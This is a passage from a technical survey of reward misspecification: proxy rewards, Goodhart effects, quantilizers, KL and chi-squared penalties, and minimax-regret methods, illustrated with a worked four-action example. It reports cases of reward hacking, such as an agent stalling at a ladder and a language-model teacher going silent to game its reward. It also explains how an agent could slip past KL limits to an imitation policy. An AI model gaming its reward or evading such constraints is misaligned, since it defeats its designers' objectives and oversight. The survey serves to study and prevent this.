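- The common state has a reward of 0. The system can stay there, or try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability at each step.
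- The next state is a means to the goal and has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on.
- The goal has a large reward, M. After one step there, the system returns to the common state.

Suppose that M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. The best policy, which always moves on from the middle state, then earns 0.97 per step on average. If the proxy gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1, staying there forever earns more proxy reward than visiting the goal occasionally. But staying there earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The proxy's error of 2 is about 2% of the range of true rewards.

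The two measures diverge as the stakes grow. Compared with remaining in the common state, the misaligned policy loses 1 per step whatever the value of M. Its regret rises from 1.97 when M is 100 to about 99 when M is 10,000, because the policy misses a larger gain. This missed gain grows without limit, so it makes up almost all of the regret when M is large.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error. The method assumes that people comparing short stretches of behaviour judge only what has already happened, and the error can arise if they also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward similarly stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key and never collected the key. The error is this harmful only if the goal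 is hard to revisit and a state on the way to it is easy to stay in and has a poor reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition of the error is probably too narrow for real settings.

Rare, very large errors in a measure are especially dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Over-optimising is more likely to be harmful when the tail is long, meaning that extreme gaps are more common.

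One could try to avoid such errors by giving the system more information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a fixed proxy would need if it scores only outcomes and a highly capable system optimises it fully. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. The bound includes 1/p because the safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

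For a system that manages the software of an energy grid, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion, the formula requires only about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups must still be independent.

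In this model, a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment is useless but safe, and the danger comes from competence. A more hopeful theorem in the same paper shows that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, gently optimising some proxy does better than the best uninformed policy. A penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies keeps the optimisation gentle.

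## Does staying close to the baseline protect the true reward?

Two policies that behave almost alike earn almost the same return, whatever the reward is. Staying close to the baseline therefore limits the harm a wrong proxy can cause. But guaranteeing an improvement requires some assumption that links the proxy to the true reward.

### A limit on the total change in behaviour

The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. It is the share of behaviour that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Going from the four-action baseline to always choosing B moves 70% of the choices, so the distance is 0.7. Each unit that moves changes the reward by at most the range of the reward function. Hence

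|J_R(π) − J_R(π0)| ≤ (largest reward − smallest reward) × total variation distance.

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a bound of this kind to reward hacking. A designer who knows the largest tolerable loss can set the permitted distance from the baseline without knowing anything about the true reward except its range.

In the example the range is 2.8, so a policy within 0.05 of the baseline loses at most 0.14. But a learner that maximises the proxy within this limit moves five percentage points of probability from C, which has the lowest proxy reward, to D, which has the highest. The proxy return rises by 0.035 and the true return falls by 0.11. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy gain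 probability, even if the baseline is perfectly trustworthy. The bound on the loss also depends on the assumed range. If D could be worth −100, the same distance would permit a loss of about 5.

### Sampling from the best part of the baseline

Quantilizers limit how much more likely any single action can become than it is under the baseline. A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the baseline, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action the baseline ever takes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on the method, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

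Out of 1,000 decisions by the four-action baseline, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the 500 with the highest proxy reward. These are all 10 choices of D, all 300 of B and 190 of A. The table shows the results for several values of q.

| q | Share of D | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1% | 0.547 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.31 | 3.2% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
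| 0.01 | 100% | 1 | −2 |

At q = 0.31, the quantilizer drops A and C and chooses almost only B. At smaller values of q, it drops some of B too, and below about q = 0.107 its true return is worse than the baseline's.

The safety proof is short. A quantilizer discards part of the baseline's behaviour and scales up the rest by 1/q, so its coverage is at most 1/q. The reweighting argument used earlier for the proxy's average error then applies to any harm that is never negative:

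expected harm ≤ (baseline's expected harm)/q.

The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that the baseline does little harm on average.

Suppose the harm is the amount by which an action's proxy reward exceeds its true reward. The baseline's average harm is 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.039, so the quantilizer's true return is at least its proxy return minus 0.039/q. For q = 0.5 this lower bound is 0.552, which guarantees a small improvement on the baseline. For q = 0.1 the bound is only 0.34.

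A designer may know only the net error, in which overrated and underrated actions cancel out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses this case. Let k be the amount by which the proxy overrates the baseline's return, and let c be the most by which it can underrate any action. Then

true return ≥ proxy return of the quantilizer − k/q − (1 − q)·c/q.

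In the example, k is 0.009 and c is 0.1. At q = 0.5 the bound is 0.512, slightly below what the baseline earns. The last term is needed because a baseline may do well only because a few very beneficial actions make up for harmful ones, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. When c is known, no other policy has a better worst case. If the underrating has no limit, only copying the baseline has any guarantee.

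Carey's experiments gave mixed results. The tasks were two simulated control problems and a pinball game, with between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts for each. Training on the proxy alone led to gaming in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other control task and in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

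A quantilizer's protection can weaken over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the four-action system decides ten times, and the harm occurs only if it chooses D every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles the chance of D at each decision, so the harm becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to whole sequences would keep the factor at 2, but ranking all possible sequences is usually impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the resulting policy. This assumption excludes harms that arise only from a combination of choices.

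### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on the improvement when the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the baseline. The proof first standardises each reward by subtracting its average under the baseline and dividing by its standard deviation there. The standardised proxy Z̃ and true reward Z both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and their product averages r.

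1. Let W = Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the baseline, W has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r², which is 1 − r².
2. Since W averages 0 under the baseline, its average under a new policy π is Σ(μ_π − μ_π0)·W.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is Σ(μ_π − μ_π0)²/μ_π0, which grows quickly when π does things that the baseline rarely does.
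4. The average of W under π is also the standardised proxy gain minus r times the standardised true gain.

Combining the last two steps gives

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the baseline. To maximise the right-hand side, a learner maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for distance from the baseline. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

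In the example, r is 0.23, σ̃ is 0.126 and σ is 0.310. A cautious way to use the proxy is to tilt the baseline by multiplying each action's probability by 1 + Z̃/2. This raises the proxy return by half a standard deviation. The new policy chooses A 48.8% of the time, B 48.2%, C 0.2% and D 2.8%. Its √χ² is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.018, and the actual gain is 0.036.

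Liu and colleagues, in their work on correlated proxies, tighten the bound. Part of any change in behaviour follows the proxy, and r already fixes what that part does to the true reward. Only the rest needs a worst-case allowance. With g for the standardised proxy gain, their bound is

true gain/σ ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The table applies both bounds to the example.

| Policy | Certified by Laidlaw and colleagues | Certified by Liu and colleagues | Actual true gain |
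|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted baseline | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | −0.021 | −0.018 | 0.092 |
| Always B | −0.361 | −0.192 | 0.262 |
| Always D | −8.09 | −2.538 | −2.538 |

The sharper bound is exact for always choosing D because D is the proxy's only error apart from scale and offset. But neither bound certifies always choosing B, the best policy. Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². With r = 0.23, √(1 − r²) is 0.97, so hardly any change other than a tilt meets this condition. With r = 0.9, it would be 0.44.

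Even a tilt may be impossible in an environment with several states, because a policy can't choose where it starts. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the method would keep the baseline. They also bound regret by subtracting the certified gain from the baseline's regret, but this helps only if someone knows that the baseline is nearly optimal.

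The designer has to know the correlation r, which depends heavily on rare events. If D had a true reward of −5, r would be −0.06, nothing could be certified, and the tilt would lose 0.018. If a sample did not include D, the estimate of r would be 1, and the penalty would disappear.

Some training methods reweight the baseline policy without anyone choosing a penalty. Developers of language models often collect answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this exactly maximizes a measure of policy improvement under a limit on χ² divergence from the baseline, and that the data determine the limit. Each action's new probability is its old one multiplied by its success rate and divided by the average success rate. If success is the real objective, the exact method never makes the policy worse,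 although the improvement may be tiny. For example, if the baseline chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

When success is judged by a proxy, imitating successful choices raises the true return if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the current policy, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. Suppose the proxy rewards in the example are click probabilities, and the system repeatedly learns to imitate the choices that got clicks. The true return rises from 0.538 to 0.555 after one round, then falls to 0.553 after two, 0.527 after three and −0.68 after ten. The correlation is negative by the second round because D has become more common. Each round stays close to the previous policy, but the assumption behind the guarantee held only for the original baseline.

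### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues use an angle to measure how far a proxy may be from the true reward. They treat each reward function as a vector with one entry for every state and action, and remove the components that cannot affect how policies compare. The angle between two rewards is then zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose optimisation is moving the occupancy measure in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it is within φ + θ of the direction of movement. It therefore rises as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which means that

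proxy gain per unit of distance > sin θ × (largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance).

At first the policy can move straight towards higher proxy reward. Later it reaches a boundary of the set of possible policies, for instance when an action's probability has fallen to zero, and has to change direction. The proxy gain per unit of distance then drops. Karwowski and colleagues stop the optimisation when the inequality fails, and they prove that for a typical optimiser this gives the best worst-case true return of any stopping point.

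Without the rule, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. The rule prevented this in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

The accompanying regret bound is much weaker. For rewards scaled to length 1, it equals the largest distance between any two occupancy measures minus cos θ times the distance between the first and last policies. Even with a perfect proxy, the bound stays positive unless the first and last policies are that largest distance apart.

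In the four-action example, the rule would prevent optimisation from starting, because the angle between the two rewards is 136 degrees. The angle gives D the same weight as A, while the correlation of 0.23 gives D a weight of 1%. The rule accounts for the possibility that optimisation starts from a uniformly random policy, where a step towards the proxy does lower the true return. A designer who trusts the baseline can use the weaker condition.

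### Choosing which distance to limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is the average of the logarithm of μ_π/μ_π0 over the new policy's behaviour, and χ² is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. A policy that always chooses D, which the baseline chooses 1% of the time, therefore has a χ² divergence of 99 but a KL divergence of only 4.6.

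Russo compares how often a policy can take an action under each limit when the baseline takes that action with a small probability δ. As δ falls, the highest permitted probability shrinks like √δ under a fixed χ² limit, but only like 1/ln(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit. The table gives the exact values when the limit is 1.

| Baseline probability | Highest under χ² | Highest under KL |
|---|---|---|
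| 1 in 100 | 11% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If the action is a disaster, a KL limit of 1 offers little protection, however rarely the baseline takes it.

The usual penalty also compares the probabilities of actions in each state, not the states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car on a cliff road, where a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn puts the car over the edge. In another of their examples, the agent takes a certain action to move from a state with no reward to one that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that takes this action 5% of the time has a return of 0.83. Lowering that rate to 0.1% reduces the return to 0.09, but raising it to 100% increases the return only to 0.99. A tight limit on action probabilities would block the improvement and still allow most of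 the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit of this kind can guarantee a lower bound on the true improvement.

The experiments compare the two kinds of penalty. The table shows the median true return over five runs, in thousands for the traffic and glucose tasks. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. In the language model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

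| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

For a model that gives a single answer, occupancy and action probabilities are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters in the last column. If we treat the policy trained on the true reward as the best policy, the χ² penalty on occupancy achieved 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. Staying close to the baseline prevented the losses in all four tasks, but the gains varied widely.

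These figures overstate how well each penalty would do in practice, because each is the result for the best of several penalty strengths as judged by the true reward, a choice a designer could not make. The method also has to estimate the occupancy ratio with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. One variant, a KL penalty on the states visited, had a good median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6 between runs, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

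How well a KL penalty works for language models also depends on the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when very large errors are rare enough (a light tail), loosening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. When large errors are more common (a heavy tail), some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the base model. Such a policy can give a tiny probability to answers with extremely high scores, which adds little KL divergence and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Despite the paper's title, the policy may do no worse than the base model. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future ones may not.

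### When the baseline is itself an imitation

So far the baseline has been a policy that people trust. A language model's base policy is instead a prediction, learned from examples, of what people would write. Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting an advanced agent's KL divergence from such an imitation is unreliable.

KL divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never choose D, and the imitation chooses it 1% of the time. Training makes the divergence from the people to the imitation small, and here it is only 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitation has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes chooses D and they never do.

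The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the people, with more weight on models with shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises the proxy. No past data can distinguish the variant from the original. If describing the event, the proxy and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore switch to maximising the proxy with a total KL divergence of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long it continues.

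More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest events have already occurred, so the agent has to wait for a more complex new one. But the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

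To test whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little.

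With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. That budget allows behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. Another language model judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a low KL divergence per word does not rule out this behaviour.

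The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can stay close to an imitation of people while behaving in a simple way that people hardly ever would, but not that maximising a proxy is simple enough for the same to apply. The agent's behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is a poor result but not a disaster. The theorem also describes an imitator that nobody can build, although Cohen and colleagues expect more careful and open-minded learning systems to come closer to it.

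They propose a pessimistic imitator as the replacement. It keeps every model of the people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model gives actions A to D the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 and 0. The lowest values are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0, which add up to 0.98. In the remaining 2% of cases, the imitator asks a person for help.

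If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people do. Any KL limit to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit to the people, and it completely rules out actions they would never take. The designer can make the probability that the true model stays in the plausible set as high as desired, but a higher probability means more requests for help. These requests become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying this close to human behaviour may keep an agent from the best superhuman performance. They have not tested the method in experiments, because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator.

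## Which comparison should be optimised when the true reward is uncertain?

A designer can keep a set of candidate rewards and choose the policy that does best in the worst case, instead of allowing for errors in a single proxy. Which policy that is depends on whether the designer measures a policy's return relative to the best policy's, relative to the baseline's, or on its own.

### Three criteria

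Besides worst-case regret and worst-case improvement, which the first section compared, a designer can use worst-case return. With π*_r for the best policy under a candidate reward r, the criteria are:

- Worst-case return: choose the policy π with the largest value of min_r J_r(π).
- Worst-case regret: choose the policy with the smallest value of max_r [ J_r(π*_r) − J_r(π) ].
- Worst-case improvement: choose the policy with the largest value of min_r [ J_r(π) − J_r(π0) ].

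Minimising regret against the best policy and maximising improvement over a baseline can favour different policies only if there are several candidate rewards. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also lets transitions and starting states differ between candidates. Petrik and colleagues used worst-case improvement over a baseline for uncertain transitions.

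Suppose the designers of the four-action system know the true rewards of A, B and C, but D may be worth either 1 or −2. B has a higher reward than A and C whichever value D has, so the best policy under each criterion assigns probability only to B and D. The table gives the results calculated from these rewards.

| Criterion | Share of D | Worst return | Worst regret | Worst improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
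| Worst-case return | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Worst-case regret | 6.7% | 0.613 | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Worst-case improvement | 1% | 0.772 | 0.198 | 0.234 |

Maximising worst-case return rules out D, since any chance of choosing D lowers the return if D is harmful. Minimising worst-case regret gives D a small probability. Choosing D with probability p gives an expected regret of 2.8p if D is worth −2 and 0.2(1 − p) if D is worth 1. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.2/3. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* similarly finds that minimising worst-case regret means randomising medical treatments when the evidence doesn't settle whether they help or harm. If the designers rule out randomising, minimising worst-case regret means choosing B, because D could fall short of B by more than it could exceed it.

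Maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline produces a policy that chooses D exactly as often as the baseline does. Using D more often reduces the improvement if D is bad, and using it less often reduces the improvement if D is good. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) derives this rule for treatments that some patients don't survive. The worst case is the largest possible benefit from treatment where the new policy treats less than the existing one, and the smallest where it treats more. When both policies choose D 1% of the time, D contributes equally to both returns and cancels out. The gain of 0.234 therefore holds whatever D is worth, even if its true value is not among the candidates.

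The candidates' values for D matter a great deal to worst-case regret, but not to the other two criteria in this example:

| Possible values of D | D under worst-case return | D under worst-case regret | D under worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0.7 | 0 | 67% | 1% |
| 1 or −2 | 0 | 6.7% | 1% |
| 1 or −2,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |

In the last row, worst-case regret is far more cautious than worst-case improvement. Maximising worst-case improvement keeps D at 1%, because dropping it would lower the guaranteed gain from 0.234 to 0.232. If D is worth −2,000, that policy returns about −19.2, slightly better than the baseline's −19.4, whereas dropping D would return 0.8. A designer could avoid this large loss by accepting the slightly smaller guarantee.

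The first row shows the opposite risk. If the designers think D is worth at least 0.7, minimising worst-case regret means choosing D two-thirds of the time. If D is actually worth −2, the return is −1.07, while a policy that keeps choosing D 1% of the time still beats the baseline. Minimising worst-case regret can therefore protect people from a disaster better than maximising worst-case improvement does, but only if the designers listed that disaster as a possibility.

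The criteria also differ in what they imply people are owed. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most a policymaker may have to pay in compensation. Under that reading, people can claim for gains they have never had, whereas if the baseline is the reference point, they can claim only for being worse off than before.

### Constants that change the worst case

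Regan and Boutilier argue in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that optimising worst-case return leads to overly conservative policies. Regret, by contrast, penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward.

Adding a constant to one candidate reward can also change which policy has the best worst-case return, and the new choice can be less cautious. Suppose we lower all four rewards by 1 in the candidate where D is good, so that B is worth −0.2 and D is worth 0. The differences between policies stay the same, and so do the choices under worst-case regret and worst-case improvement. But always choosing B now has its lowest return in this candidate, so maximising worst-case return means choosing D a third of the time. If D is harmful, the return is then −0.13, compared with 0.8 before.

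Such constants matter in practice because the usual model of human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards, so preference data cannot determine whether all the rewards should be higher by 1. Subtracting a reference return removes the constant. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures worst-case value relative to a fixed reference distribution of behaviour. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) similarly optimises a language model's policy against an adversarial reward model, chosen to minimise the policy's gain over a baseline plus a penalty for fitting the human preference data badly.

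### Asking only the questions that reduce regret

Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, a result that *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Xu and Mannor. Regan and Boutilier's method starts with a short list of rewards and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over that list. It then searches all feasible rewards for the one under which this policy has the most regret and adds that reward to the list. It repeats these steps until no feasible reward gives the policy more regret than the rewards already listed. In the example, a list that contains only D = 1 leads to always choosing D. The search then finds D = −2, under which that policy has a regret of 2.8, and the next policy is the 6.7% mixture.

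The search is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. An approximation that drops this requirement was much faster. In small random problems, it changed the worst-case regret by well under 10% on average.

The designers can also reduce the uncertainty by asking people about the reward. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least the midpoint of its remaining possible range. They compared two ways of choosing the next question. One always asks about the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's best alternative, visits that state and action, and asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy receives cannot change the regret, so this rule never asks about it.

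They tested both on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated answers without errors. With the second rule, regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Asking about the widest range left only 16% of the uncertainty, but regret fell more slowly. A larger problem, which divided computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. About 200 questions brought regret almost to zero, and they covered only 12% of the combinations. Questions chosen to support worst-case return covered 68% and produced worse policies.

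In the four-action example, a single question is enough to identify the best action. If D could be worth anything from −2 to 1, the designers ask people whether it is worth at least −0.5. Once people say no, B is the best action under every remaining candidate reward, so the designers don't need to know exactly how bad D is.

They would need to know if they later considered a new option that carried a small risk of D. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) objects more generally that a bound on regret for one set of policies does not usually hold for another. It also points out that minimax-regret questioning bounds regret once the answers are in, but does not limit the number of questions in advance. The available policies in organ allocation keep changing, so the paper instead tries to learn each stakeholder's values.

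### Doing at least as well as an expert under every candidate

In apprenticeship learning, the learner watches an expert act but never sees the reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its collisions, and trained the learner to match the expert's average features. The learner's return is then close to the expert's whatever the weights are. But this also means that the learner can't do much better than the expert, even when the expert is mediocre.

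*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) replaced matching the expert with improving on the expert in the worst case. The learner chooses a policy to maximise its gain over the expert, while an adversary chooses the reward weights to minimise that gain. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. A policy that does better than the expert on every feature then has a higher return under every possible reward.

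The learner can always guarantee a gain of at least zero over the expert, even if the expert is incompetent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the adversary chooses the weights first. The learner would then know the reward and could play the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's.

In the four-action example, we can treat the two columns of rewards as features, the true reward as a weighted average of them, and the baseline as the expert. The learner then chooses B 96.5% of the time and D 3.5%, and it gains at least 0.16 under any weights. It chooses D more often than the baseline's 1% because the columns now disagree about B too, and choosing D some of the time makes up for B's lower value in the proxy column.

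With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% risk of failure, the guarantee requires about 120,000 demonstrations to reduce the slack to 0.3, even when every other source of error is zero. It also depends on having the right features. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by 0.1 in some state, the permitted loss against the expert grows by 2, so leaving out an important feature can make the guarantee worthless. Syed and Schapire's algorithm also works without an expert. If the designer sets the expert's features to zero, it maximises worst-case return.

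Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give each candidate reward a probability based on the expert's behaviour. Their method maximises a weighted sum of the average result over all candidates and the average over only the worst ones, for instance the worst 5%. The designer sets the weights and chooses whether the result is the return or the gain over the expert, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret.

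The two versions behaved differently in a grid world with white and red cells whose penalties were unknown. The expert walked only on white cells, but from some states it never visited, the shortest way to the exit leads through red. When the designer considered only the worst 5% of candidate rewards, the version based on return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty, which would make a detour worse. The version based on gain over the expert avoided red. High penalties on white cells would lower the expert's return too, so they matter less to the comparison, whereas high penalties on red cells would lower only the learner's return.

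Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. In the four-action example, suppose D is worth −2 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is otherwise worth 1. Averaged over the worst 5% of cases, D is then worth 0.94, more than B's 0.8, so both versions always choose D. They avoid this only if the probability of harm is above 1 in 300. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extend the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics, but the extension does not guarantee safety either.

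### Robust regret for language models

A common way to handle uncertainty about a language model's reward is to train several reward models and combine their scores for each answer. The combined score can be the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula,

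combined score = −β · ln( average of e^(−score/β) ).

The formula gives the average score when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average gives the same result as the formula if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Suppose nine of ten models score D at 1 and one scores it at −2. The average is 0.7, and the formula gives −0.07 for β = 1 and −1.77 for β = 0.1. The matching variance rule gives −3.8 for β = 0.1, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues think the minimum is suitable only when the reward model may be arbitrarily wrong.

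All these rules judge an answer by its own pessimistic score. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for minimising worst-case regret instead. For each prompt, their candidates are all rewards whose errors, added up over the possible answers, come to at most δ. Under this assumption, maximising worst-case return means maximising

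proxy return − δ · (probability of the most likely answer).

The penalty is the same whichever answer is most likely, so it doesn't depend on the proxy's ranking. The policy that minimises worst-case regret keeps most of the probability on the proxy's top answer and gives the rest to close competitors, including more of them as δ grows. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, this policy earns at least as much true reward as the policy with the best worst-case return.

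In the four-action example, the proxy ranks the worst action first. The table applies each criterion to the proxy column and shows how often it chooses D, followed by the true return. The actual errors add up to 3.2, so the set includes the true reward only from the second row on.

| δ | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, −0.23 | 60%, −0.91 | 1%, 0.54 |
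| 3.2 | 25%, −0.13 | 37%, −0.38 | 1%, 0.54 |
| no limit | 25%, −0.13 | 25%, −0.13 | 1%, 0.54 |

Minimising worst-case regret does worst here because it relies on the proxy's ranking. Its worst case is also a missed gain, in which the true reward of a single answer that the policy rarely gives exceeds the proxy score by the full δ. Spreading probability over more answers limits this regret, so the policy becomes uniform as δ grows without limit. In the example, the uniform policy has a true return of −0.125. For a language model, it would produce random text. Maximising worst-case improvement returns the baseline instead, which happens in the example as soon as δ exceeds 0.9.

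Wang and colleagues' training method is unlikely to approach the uniform limit, because it samples answers from the language model. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward of high-scoring answers that have a low probability, and raises δ as the model moves away from its initial policy.

A language model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on a small reward model and judged with a larger one. The table gives each method's highest improvement over the initial policy during training, averaged over five runs.

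| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full method | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 |

These results support the claim that worst-case return gives up too much, but they are weaker evidence that worst-case regret prevents reward hacking. A designer without access to the larger reward model could not have stopped each run at its peak, and Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to tune the method's settings. The simpler version did slightly worse than both standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues did not test worst-case improvement.

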